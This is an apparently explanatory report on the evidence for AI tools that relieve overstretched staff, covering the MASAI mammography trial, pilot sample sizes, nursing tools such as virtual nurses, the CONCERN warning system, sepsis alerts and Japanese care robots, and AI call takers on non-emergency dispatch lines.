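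The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) measured the first of these outcomes unusually well. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and two specialist radiologists normally read each one. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, these radiologists are scarce. The university's researchers wanted to know whether AI could reduce the radiologists' reading without missing more cancers.

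Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women in equal proportions to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have had similar risks of cancer, and other changes in Swedish healthcare during those years should have affected both equally.

In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. Under the rule set out in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. This saved 44.2% of the readings. It could not have saved more than half, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

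Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other, a 29% increase. About 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm in each group, so the increase did not come from recalling more healthy women.

Finding more cancers does not prove that women are better off, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble. Diagnosing one of these is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary treatment. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers. These are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Radiologists missed some of them on the mammogram, and others grew later. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

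Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that, after every woman had completed two years of follow-up, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cancers) and 1.76 in the other group (93 cancers). Lund University announced this as 12% fewer, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

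The trial required only that AI-supported reading not be much worse. The researchers had decided in advance to accept it if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and the upper limit of 18% just met that condition. A rise of 18% would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened. Screening programmes and the women who use them would have to judge whether that was acceptable in return for 44% less reading, though there was most likely no such rise.

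Sensitivity improved more clearly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55). About two-thirds of the improvement would have appeared even if the number of interval cancers had stayed the same, because screening found more cancers. If some of those extra cancers were harmless, the improvement in sensitivity overstates the benefit.

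The two groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the remaining 1.2 may be due to chance, and some are probably cancers that the other group's radiologists will find at a later screening. The rest may be overdiagnosis. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel took a favourable view because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but invasive cancers can also grow slowly, so counting the cancers found in both groups at later screenings would be a better test. None of the trial's published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

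MASAI avoided the dispute over what to compare AI with by using the full staffing standard, two radiologists per mammogram, as its control. The result should therefore satisfy both managers who cannot find enough readers and unions that want the standard kept. Because no group had one radiologist reading alone without AI, the trial cannot show how much the AI's marks on the images helped, or how many of the second readings would have been unnecessary anyway.

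The trial also did not test what happens to radiologists' unaided skill after years of reading with AI. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial's readers had moderate to high experience. They had learned to read mammograms without the software. A radiologist who trains with it from the start may be less able to notice when it is wrong, and the trial, which recruited its last patient in 2022, cannot show whether this happens. Miranda Gómez also pointed out that the trial took place in one country with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and that it collected no data on ethnicity.

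The software has changed since then too. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. When researchers ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same past mammograms, the newer one gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both gave the top score to only about 45% of the interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule one radiologist would have read more than half of those mammograms alone. The newer version looks better, but a hospital that installs it is relying on a trial of the older one.

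The MASAI result is least useful for judging systems that remove people altogether, because a radiologist looked at every mammogram in the trial. Nobody looks at a case that a filter discards or a call that an AI call taker completes.

### When a pilot is too small

MASAI included more than 100,000 women, but its main result rested on 175 interval cancers. Serious cases are a small share of most reviewers' work, so a pilot can cover thousands of cases without including enough serious ones to show whether outcomes improve.

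If a pilot ends with no missed emergencies, the highest miss rate that is still plausible is about 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of emergencies in the pilot. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, and gave it for n above 30.

If software misses a share p of emergencies, its chance of catching all n of them is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule's figure of roughly 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the miss rate were higher, the software would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect record. The same calculation gives the number of faultless drafts, 352, that an employer would need before letting AI drafts go out unread.

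The n in the formula is the number of emergencies, but suppliers usually report the number of calls. In a pilot of 5,000 calls where one in 50 is an emergency, n is 100, and a perfect record is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%. If only one call in 1,000 is an emergency, the same pilot contains five, which is too few for the shortcut. The full formula gives an upper limit of 45%. Software that missed 45% of emergencies would still have a one in 20 chance of catching all five.

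To be 95% sure that the miss rate is below 1%, a centre needs 300 emergencies without a miss. A line that takes 1,000 calls a day would reach that number in 15 days if one call in 50 is an emergency, and in 300 days if one in 1,000 is. A single miss raises the requirement to about 470 emergencies. These figures assume that someone has established what happened to every caller, because a lack of complaints is very weak evidence of a low miss rate.

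Comparing the software with people takes far more cases, because people miss emergencies too. Suppose call takers miss 5% and the centre wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 7%. The usual formula gives a sample of about 2,200 emergencies handled by people and another 2,200 handled by the software. At one emergency per 50 calls, that is 220,000 calls, or more than seven months of work for the whole line.

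Staged emergencies are a quicker way to find serious faults. Actors could make 300 test calls in a few weeks, using difficult accents, background noise and vague descriptions. A centre could also play recordings of real emergencies to the software, although a recorded caller cannot answer its questions. A system that fails these tests is not ready for the public, but the tests can miss faults that appear only in emergencies nobody thought to stage.

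### Choosing a trial design

In parallel running, the software processes live cases but staff cannot see its output, and the organisation later compares the software's decisions with those of the staff. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how an NHS trust tested chest X-ray software this way before relying on it to pick out possible lung cancers. Because radiologists did not see the results, the software could not bias their reading or delay anyone's care.

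This is a good first test for a filter or an AI call taker. People still handle every case, so the organisation can find out what the software would have missed before anyone depends on it. Emergencies that the software recognised and people did not also give some idea of how many cases the staff miss on their own. But somebody has to investigate the disagreements, and an overstretched team may not have time. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 evaluations of this kind published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, and far fewer checked the software's output against what clinicians had established about the patients.

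Parallel running cannot directly show that a tool reduces workload, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, because nobody's work changes. It also does not show how people will behave once they can see the output. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, GPT-4, a 2023 model, scored 92% on difficult written cases when it worked alone, which is the only score parallel running would have measured. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who could not.

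People may also do worse with a tool than its accuracy would suggest. In a small experiment, ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, they typically found 71% unaided and 39% with the prompts. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop in ordinary screening could be much smaller. Even so, an evaluator who tested the software without showing readers its prompts, and assumed they would catch 71% of the cancers it missed, could be badly wrong.

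A live trial is therefore also needed. MASAI assigned individual women at random, and a call centre could do the same with calls, sending some to the software and others to a person. This design could count missed emergencies, but it could not measure the software's effect on waiting times, because all the callers who reach a person share one queue, and diverting some calls shortens the wait for everyone else.

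A staggered rollout avoids this problem by assigning whole sites. Six call centres could switch the software on one at a time, two months apart, in random order. If a public campaign reduced calls halfway through, it would affect both the centres with the software and those still waiting for it, so comparing them would still be fair. Every centre eventually gets the software, which can make the design easier to accept for managers who are desperate for help. The analysis has to account for changes over time, because more centres have the software in later months. With only six centres, a hiring drive at one of them could still distort the result.

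Four US stroke centres took part in a trial of this kind. Software detected blocked arteries in brain scans and alerted the treatment team through a messaging system. Among 243 patients, doctors started the procedure to remove the clot about 11 minutes sooner with the software. Faster treatment is a good sign in stroke care, but the researchers planned the trial to be large enough to measure treatment times, and it was too small to establish whether patients recovered better.

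Before-and-after studies are the cheapest and the easiest to misread. In the earlier example of a ten-person call centre, diverting a representative fifth of calls cut the average wait from 120 seconds to 16. Adding two call takers would have the same effect. If they started in the same month as an AI system that did nothing useful, a manager comparing the months before and after would credit the software with the whole improvement and might decide the new call takers were unnecessary.

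A fall in demand has a similar effect. If the same ten people receive 10% fewer calls, the average wait drops to 41 seconds without any software. Lower demand can also hide a decline in safety. Suppose a centre misses 30 of 600 emergencies in the month before it installs AI, and 28 of 400 in a quieter month afterwards. Although it misses fewer emergencies, the share it misses has risen from 5% to 7%. Employers also often buy software after an unusually bad spell, when the next few months would probably have been better anyway.

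Hospitals have had this problem with safety programmes that involved no AI. From 2009 to 2011, English intensive care units took part in Matching Michigan, a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins. Infection rates in adult units fell by 60%, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, but the health service was making other changes at the time, and units differed in how they detected and reported infections. Researchers who visited units for *Explaining Matching Michigan* saw staff widely using the recommended practices in every unit, including two that were not in the programme. Some of the fall might well have happened without the programme.

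An employer that can only manage a before-and-after study should record staffing and demand every month and find a similar organisation that is not installing the software, as the NHS 111 researchers did with their three control areas. If the average wait falls by 100 seconds at the centre with AI and by 60 seconds at a comparable centre without it, a reasonable first estimate is that the software accounts for 40 seconds of the reduction. That estimate does not hold if only one centre has just hired more people.

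## Nursing: remote nurses, alerts and robots

A hospital that buys a tool to help its nurses could instead spend the money on more nurses, and researchers have studied the benefits of doing so for decades. In *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (2014), Linda Aiken of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues examined the records of 422,730 surgical patients in 300 hospitals. For each additional patient per nurse, the odds of dying within 30 days of admission were 7% higher. If 1.3% of patients would otherwise die, that is about one extra death for every 1,100 patients. No ward could spot a change that small in its own figures, so a hospital can let staffing fall for years without noticing the extra deaths.

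Hospitals with more nurses may also have better surgeons or newer equipment, so this link does not prove that adding nurses saves lives. A law in Queensland, Australia, provided a better test. From 2016, it limited 27 public hospitals to an average of four patients per nurse by day and seven at night on many wards. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 that the law did not cover. Over two years, the odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals the law covered and did not clearly change in the others.

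Some hospitals have filled gaps with nursing assistants, who have less training than registered nurses. In *Nursing skill mix in European hospitals* (2017), Aiken and colleagues estimated that replacing one registered nurse with one assistant for every 25 patients was associated with 21% higher odds of death. They compared hospitals at a single point in time, so the estimate has the same weakness as the 2014 one, but it is still a reason for caution about automating part of a nurse's job. An assistant can wash a patient as well as a nurse can, but the nurse may also notice that the patient is breathing faster than in the morning. A hospital that gives the task to someone else, or to a machine, can lose such observations.

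### Nurses on a screen

In virtual nursing, a registered nurse works off site and talks to patients and ward staff by video. The remote nurse may interview new patients, explain medicines to patients going home, fill in records, or watch someone who is likely to fall. Although a nurse does this work rather than AI, virtual nursing tests an assumption behind many AI tools, that taking tasks off the ward reduces the workload of the nurses who stay there.

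Muir, Maye and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Nursing for the Care of Hospitalized Patients*, surveyed 880 bedside nurses in 418 US hospitals where virtual nurses worked. Of these nurses, 57% said that virtual nurses did not reduce their workload, including 10% who said it had increased. Only 8% said their workload had fallen by a lot. They were more positive about the quality of care, which 53% thought had improved, though only 11% saw a large improvement.

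Much of the disappointment seems to come from the jobs that hospitals gave the remote nurses. The most common was watching patients. A remote observer who sees a confused patient climbing out of bed can speak over a loudspeaker or ring the ward, but ward staff still have to go to the room. One nurse complained of a colleague on a screen "calling me 50 times". Nurses were happier to hand over admissions and discharges, where the remote nurse can finish most of the job alone. This explanation is an inference from the nurses' written comments, since the researchers knew little about how each hospital ran its programme. Khairat and Clipper (2025), in *Virtual Nursing and the Future of Workforce Sustainability*, similarly thought that remote nurses do best with separate tasks that have clear boundaries.

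Remote nurses may also do these tasks with fewer distractions. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* (Sossong, Kalaydjian and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of emergency departments in which virtual nurses were interrupted an average of 1.4 times per admission assessment, compared with 1.8 times for nurses who did the assessment in person.

A pilot on a 35-bed ward at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York shows that small practical details can limit how much work remote nurses take off bedside nurses. For *Virtual Nursing Pilot in the Inpatient Setting*, Gorbenko, Bailon and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who worked on the pilot. Bedside nurses had expected trouble, but they came to like the service and felt they were doing less overtime. However, the remote nurses could not print on the ward, so a bedside nurse had to log in, find each patient's discharge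 papers and print them. An admission that needed an interpreter could take over an hour by video instead of the usual half hour, and some bedside nurses did those admissions themselves. The researchers relied on what staff told them and did not measure overtime, and half of the people they approached did not take part.

The evidence on patient outcomes is harder to interpret. *Virtual nursing implementation and 30-day patient readmissions* (Khairat, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) matched 4,662 video discharges with 4,662 in-person discharges of similar patients at nine hospitals in the southeastern United States. Patients returned to the emergency department within 30 days after 3.7% of the video discharges and 13.3% of the in-person discharges.

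That would be a large effect for one conversation, and the team's further analyses give smaller figures. When they counted only each patient's first discharge, the rates were 4.7% for video and 7.3% for in-person discharge. The in-person rate had dropped by almost half, which suggests that patients who came back repeatedly accounted for much of the original gap. Hospitals also offered video discharge only to alert and responsive patients, who may cope better at home anyway. A third analysis used the fact that the hospitals started at different times, as in the staggered rollout described earlier, though not in random order. It found a fall of 1.5 percentage points across all eligible patients. This is the best available estimate of what a whole hospital gained, but it does not measure the conversation's effect on one person, because many eligible patients never saw a virtual nurse.

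An earlier evaluation, which Sossong and colleagues summarise, found no significant difference between virtual nursing and usual care in deaths, transfers to intensive care or length of stay. However, it did not rule out an increase in deaths. It estimated 4.3 more deaths per 1,000 patients with virtual nursing, and the data were consistent with anything from three fewer to 12 more.

Bedside nurses worried most about how managers would count remote nurses. "Management is trying to count them in the floor staffing ratio," one told Muir and colleagues, adding that she would rather have another person on the ward. Khairat and Clipper confirm that US policy has not settled whether virtual nurses count towards staffing ratios. Suppose a ward has 24 patients and four nurses, and its manager counts a remote nurse as one of the four. The three bedside nurses then have eight patients each instead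 of six. In Aiken's 2014 estimate, two more patients per nurse are associated with about 14% higher odds of death. The remote nurse would take some work off the other three, but no study has tested whether that makes up for having one fewer nurse at the bedside.

In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Muir warned of the "Doorman Fallacy", the mistake of treating a complex job as a list of separate tasks. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door still gets its door opened, but it loses the person who recognised guests and watched the street.

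### A warning system built on nurses' worry

One AI system uses the kind of noticing that such a swap can lose. Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change much, for example because the patient looks paler, seems slightly confused, or takes longer to recover after turning over in bed. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* explains that worried nurses take extra readings and add comments to the electronic record. But other staff seldom look at those comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which describes the thinking behind the system.

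The system is called CONCERN, for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses). Its developers trained a machine-learning model on 217,166 past hospital stays to predict whether a patient would deteriorate in the next 24 hours. The model uses what nurses write, and when and how often they write it. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on the list that doctors and nurses see when they log in. It sounds no alarm. Anyone on the team can click the icon to see the reasons for the score.

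*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested the system on 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States. The researchers randomly chose 37 units where staff would see the icons, while staff on the other 37 worked as usual. They assigned whole units because a doctor or nurse who saw icons for some patients might treat the others differently. Each hospital group took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in April 2025.

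The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. In the CONCERN group, 181 patients died in 33,024 stays (0.55%), compared with 265 in 27,869 stays (0.95%) in the comparison group. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated that CONCERN reduced the risk of death by 36%, with a plausible range of 22% to 47%. NEJM Journal Watch converted the raw percentages into one fewer death for every 250 patients. That slightly overstates the benefit, because the comparison group happened to include 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group nine. A 36% reduction from 0.95% would be one fewer death for about every 300 patients, which is still a very large benefit from adding an icon to a list.

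The preprint's analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and later died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Such transfers were about 25% more likely with CONCERN, so some deaths could have gone uncounted. This probably does not explain the whole reduction in deaths. At the comparison group's rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 447 transfers and 314 deaths. It had 505 transfers and 181 deaths, which is 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had later died, more than half of the reduction would remain. This calculation assumes that CONCERN did not also shift transfers toward sicker patients. A total of all deaths in hospital would be more convincing.

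The preprint reported that stays were 11% shorter, and Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* announced a saving of more than half a day. A 2026 correction lowered the reduction to about 4%, or roughly seven hours of a week-long stay.

The extra transfers may well have saved lives, since patients tend to do better when they reach intensive care early. But they also shifted work from ward nurses to intensive care nurses. Liu, reviewing the trial for the medical site JournalFeed, advised hospitals to increase intensive care capacity before adopting the system. Rossetti and colleagues did not measure nurses' workload on the wards or in intensive care, so nobody knows whether CONCERN reduced it.

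In Aiken's staffing research, going from four patients per nurse to eight raises the odds of death by about 31% (7% for each added patient, compounded). CONCERN lowers the risk of death by 36%. A manager might multiply the two effects and wrongly conclude that a ward could install the software, double each nurse's patients and still have 16% fewer deaths than before.

The two effects cannot be combined in this way, because the software depends on nurses who are present and have time to worry. A nurse with eight patients will make fewer of the extra checks that the model uses as a sign of concern. Powell and colleagues found that overworked trauma doctors let their record-keeping slip, and overworked nurses might do the same. The most dangerous wards could then show the most green icons, and a doctor prone to automation bias might find them reassuring. Rossetti said the system would not work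 without nurses' decisions and expert opinions.

She and her colleagues point out that patients benefited even though the trial took place during the pandemic, when many hospitals were poorly staffed. This suggests that the system can also work on poorly staffed wards. But the preprint does not compare units with more and fewer nurses, so it cannot show how far staffing could fall before the signal weakens.

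### Alerts that add to the work

The sepsis alarm described earlier, which missed two-thirds of cases, was the first version of a model from Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems to hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune using data from its own past patients.

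The second version of the sepsis model is clearly better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For a fair comparison, they set the cut-offs at each site so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the site, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the second version went on to develop sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those flagged by the first.

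Those percentages still mean a lot of checking. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The second version would flag roughly 190 of the 1,000, including 25 of the 41. Staff would assess about 165 patients who never developed sepsis and get no warning about 16 who did.

The software recalculates every patient's risk every 15 minutes, so the burden grows if one patient can set off many alerts in a shift. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another independent test of the second version, treated each score above the cut-off as a separate alert and found about 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts about a patient for a while after the first. They also found that the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site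 to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could miss many more patients than it expected or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

The model's warnings can also come too late to help. When they were correct, they typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff ordered antibiotics or tests for infection, depending on the site. An hour and a half may be useful on a quiet ward, but not on one where the nurse cannot reach the patient in that time. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations had the new version of the model and more than 100 still had the original.

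Accuracy does not guarantee better outcomes, and the randomised evidence on outcomes is thin. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems that watch for deterioration outside intensive care. Only six were similar enough and had suitable data to be pooled in an analysis of deaths. For alerts from predictive models, the pooled result was compatible with anything from a 39% reduction in the odds of death to more than a doubling. The analysis did not include the CONCERN trial, because that trial mixed ordinary wards with intensive care and reported its results in a different form. It also left out a trial by Tarabichi and colleagues of Epic's sepsis alert in an emergency department, in which patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. That alert went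 to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians, which may have helped.

Good predictions sometimes fail to help because nobody acts on them. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a trial by Bailey and colleagues with 19,116 patients in one US hospital. The software picked out patients at high risk of dying or needing intensive care and sent alerts about them to the nurse in charge of the ward. Patients whose alerts reached the nurse were as likely to die or move to intensive care as similar patients whose alerts nobody saw. The nurse may have already known about these patients, or may have had no one to send.

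Staff can also undermine a trial by trusting the tool too soon. In a trial of AI risk displays that Yin and colleagues reviewed, clinicians tended to move the patients they thought were sickest into beds with a display. This made sense for the patients, but it spoiled the comparison.

A simpler alert may have done better. Critical Care Reviews describes a trial in five Saudi hospitals of a fixed rule that warns of possible sepsis from a patient's breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Wards switched from hidden to visible alerts in stages and, after adjustment, had fewer deaths when staff could see the alerts. Yin and colleagues combined this trial with an earlier one of a rule-based alert and estimated 14% lower odds of death, but the result was also compatible with an increase. Hospitals therefore have no good reason yet to assume that a more sophisticated model will save more lives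 than a rule a nurse could work out on paper.

Some hospitals have remote nurses deal with alerts first, to spare staff on the ward. In the programme that *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) evaluated, a model flagged patients, and remote nurses then checked their records and contacted the hospital's rapid-response team if they agreed. Death rates were lower where the programme was running, though the study was not a randomised trial. Houston Methodist, a group of nine Texas hospitals, has a similar arrangement for the 2,000 to 3,000 patients who wear its monitoring devices. Sossong and colleagues, who work there, say that technicians see the alerts first, then intensive care nurses at a central hub, and then the rapid-response team if necessary. In both cases, bedside nurses escape most of the false alarms because the hospitals planned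 for the displaced work and hired other people to do it.

Alerts might also ease nurses' workload by helping a ward divide patients among them. Charge nurses, who run the shift, used risk scores from CHARTwatch, a Canadian system, when they assigned patients, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*. A nurse with two high-risk patients could then have fewer patients in total. Trials that count only deaths and transfers do not measure this benefit.

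### AI that writes the notes

Nurses spend much of a shift typing, so software that does it for them could ease their workload. "Ambient" AI tools listen to a conversation between a clinician and a patient and draft the record. Sossong and colleagues found fairly consistent evidence that the tools save time. In one emergency department study, staff spent a median of 165 seconds per patient on documentation during a shift with the software and 230 without it. In a randomised trial of two such products, users' well-being improved with both, and one also reduced the effort they felt their work took.

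Almost all of this evidence concerns doctors. The review covers research published up to July 2026 and describes no trial with ward nurses. The results may not carry over, because a doctor's note often summarises one conversation, a task the software does well. A nurse's record is mostly readings, checklists and medicines given, entered in small pieces over 12 hours, often with nobody speaking. The software's drafts also leave things out and sometimes include things that never happened. Adding a patient's missing allergy is quick, but noticing that it is missing could be hard at the end of a long shift.

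The doctors' results also suggest that at least some of the saved time goes into handling more cases. In a study at several sites, clinicians who used the software spent 13 fewer minutes in the electronic record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, and they saw about one more patient every two weeks. Of the three uses of saved hours set out earlier, handling more cases gives the least relief to the person doing the work.

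Automatic records could also interfere with CONCERN. The model treats an extra blood pressure reading as a sign of worry because a nurse had to decide to take it. If a wearable sensor takes readings every hour regardless, or software fills in comments that a nurse would once have written only about a worrying patient, extra readings and comments may no longer indicate concern. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is also at some risk, since *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists nursing assessments among its inputs. A hospital that bought a documentation tool after installing either model would need to test the model again.

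### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

The only studies here that looked closely at staffing are about robots in Japanese nursing homes. Japan has a very old population and too few care workers, and its government has subsidised the robots. Some help staff lift residents out of bed or help residents walk. Others are closer to sensors, and alert staff when a resident gets up at night. Few of them resemble the AI systems in hospitals, but the monitoring robots do a similar job to the virtual nurses who watch patients.

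*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) used a national survey of nursing homes to find out whether robots replaced people. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would have been misleading, because a well-run home might both buy robots and keep its staff. The study therefore used differences in how generously prefectures, Japan's regional governments, subsidized robots. If the subsidies affected staffing only by persuading homes to buy robots, then staffing differences between more and less generous prefectures reveal the robots' effect.

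Using this method, the economists estimated that robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses, mainly on flexible contracts, and made it easier to keep staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, which the economists took as a sign of lighter duties, although nurses who relied on the money might not have welcomed the change.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2024), by the same three researchers, followed homes over several years using their own survey. Homes that adopted robots again had more staff and better retention, and the link was strongest for monitoring robots and for care workers without regular contracts. Quality of care also seems to have improved. These homes used physical restraints less, and fewer of their residents had pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying in one position for too long.

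The evidence that the robots caused the changes in employment and retention is reasonably good, because the subsidy method and the later survey agree. That conclusion could still be wrong if prefectures that subsidised robots were also spending more on recruitment, or had worse shortages to begin with. For quality of care, the evidence shows only an association. A new, energetic manager might buy robots, hire staff and stop tying residents to their beds in the same year, and the survey would show all three changes together.

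Conditions in Japan may also partly explain the result. Nursing homes there must employ at least one nurse or care worker for every three residents, so they could not have replaced many workers with robots. Most were trying to hire and could not find enough applicants. A US hospital with no legal staffing minimum and pressure to cut costs might use the same robots differently.

### Which tools brought relief

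Nursing researchers have usually measured either nurses' workload or patients' outcomes, but relief depends on both. CONCERN has the strongest evidence on patients' outcomes but no figures on nurses' workload. Remote nurses who handle admissions and discharges probably save bedside nurses some time, and the readmission figures are mildly encouraging, but an increase in deaths remains possible. The case for remote observation is much weaker, because bedside nurses often have to respond in person. The sepsis models certainly create work. Epic's alert did well in one emergency department trial, but the trials of predictive alerts that Yin and colleagues combined do not show fewer deaths. The Japanese robots come closest on both measures, provided that they caused the increase in staff, the better retention and the signs of better care.

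None of the hospital studies reports how many nurses a unit employed a year after the tool arrived. Khairat and Clipper list retention and burnout among the open questions in virtual nursing research, and Muir told Penn LDI that her team's next project would cover burnout and nurses' plans to leave. Those measures are worthwhile, but a hospital could leave a retired nurse's post unfilled even if the remaining nurses were content with their jobs.

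Payroll records would show directly whether the hospitals added virtual nurses to their wards or replaced bedside nurses with them, and collecting the records would cost little. The nine hospitals in the readmission study introduced virtual nursing on different dates between 2022 and 2024, so Khairat and colleagues could run the same before-and-after comparison on the hours that bedside nurses worked per patient instead of readmissions.

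## Emergency dispatch: AI on the non-emergency line

US emergency call centres have been short of staff for years. Between 2019 and 2022, one in four jobs at 911 centres was vacant, according to figures from two industry bodies, reported by the news service Stateline and relayed by NCJA, a US criminal justice association. Milwaukee Magazine's *Waukesha County is Leading Wisconsin* cites a 2023 survey in which more than a third of centres had vacancy rates above 30%.

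The remaining staff cover the vacant shifts. In October 2026 the 911 centre in Cayuga County, New York, was scheduling dispatchers for 16-hour double shifts, and another employee was about to leave. Staff had already worked 311 hours of overtime by the middle of the month, according to *Cayuga County 911 dispatchers face double shifts as another employee resigns* (2026). That is about as many hours as four full-time employees work in two weeks.

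### Why dispatchers answer routine calls

Most calls to these centres are not emergencies. The centre for Salt Lake County, Utah, receives about 850,000 calls a year, of which 600,000 are non-emergency. Officials told KSL (*AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*) that about 70% of those non-emergency calls were routine questions, such as how to file a police report. Routine questions therefore account for about 420,000 calls a year, or about half the total.

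Non-emergency calls usually come in on a separate number, but the same centre answers them because someone who can send help has to be within reach. Some callers need a police officer, and a few have an emergency and have rung the wrong number. Sharing staff also keeps queues shorter, since larger teams cope better with bursts of calls.

A dispatcher who is explaining how to pay a parking fine is not free to take the next 911 call. Each dispatcher at the police department in Sparks, Nevada, also works a radio channel while answering the phone, according to Police1, a police news site. Max Keenan, whose company Aurelian sells AI call takers, complained in WCPO's *Hamilton County Emergency Communications Center's proposed AI system on hold* that centres train people like Navy SEALs and then "use them as mall cops".

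Taking routine calls away from dispatchers mostly helps routine callers, because dispatchers already answer emergencies first. In the ten-person centre described earlier, suppose three calls in ten are emergencies and dispatchers finish their current call before taking the next. If AI completes a fifth of all calls, all of them routine, the average wait falls from about 165 seconds to 22 for routine callers and from 16 seconds to 6 for emergency callers. Ten seconds can matter in an emergency, but a centre has to measure the two waits separately to know whether it has saved that time.

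### One call, step by step

Suppose a man calls his county's non-emergency number late at night because he hears shouting next door. The AI call taker answers immediately and asks how it can help.

In Onondaga County, New York, calls to the 911 centre's ten-digit numbers go straight to the AI, and staff can also transfer calls that they judge not to be emergencies, according to Central Current's *Onondaga County begins using AI to translate, transcribe and summarize 911 calls*. A hurried call taker could therefore transfer an emergency to the AI by mistake.

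The software then has to work out what the man is saying. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told Central Current that AI transcription is more likely to miss words when people are rushed, crying, or using headphones or a speaker. Callers with an emergency are more likely to be rushed or crying, so the software may be least accurate on their calls. A test that used only calm callers would not reveal this.

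Support for other languages is a strong argument for these systems, but also a weak point. Salt Lake County's agent supports 30 languages and the one in Oregon's Willamette Valley supports 45, so a caller who would otherwise wait for an interpreter may get help sooner. But the number of languages does not show how well the software handles each one. Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who studies multilingual AI, warned that systems trained on few examples from native speakers can use outdated words that callers do not understand, and sometimes invent words. In Onondaga County, the languages most spoken by people with limited English include Nepali and Burmese. A centre there would need to test with speakers of those languages, because a good result in Spanish would be little evidence that the system handles them well.

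For a noise complaint, the software then asks for details to pass to the officers who will respond. The man might say only that his neighbours are loud, even if he has also heard something break and a woman cry out. A dispatcher who noticed him hesitate might ask what else he had heard. Winters pointed out that callers may not feel comfortable saying exactly what is happening, and that call takers learn to draw it out of them. The risk of missing an emergency is even greater when the woman herself calls, because she may pretend to be asking about something else while her attacker is in the room.

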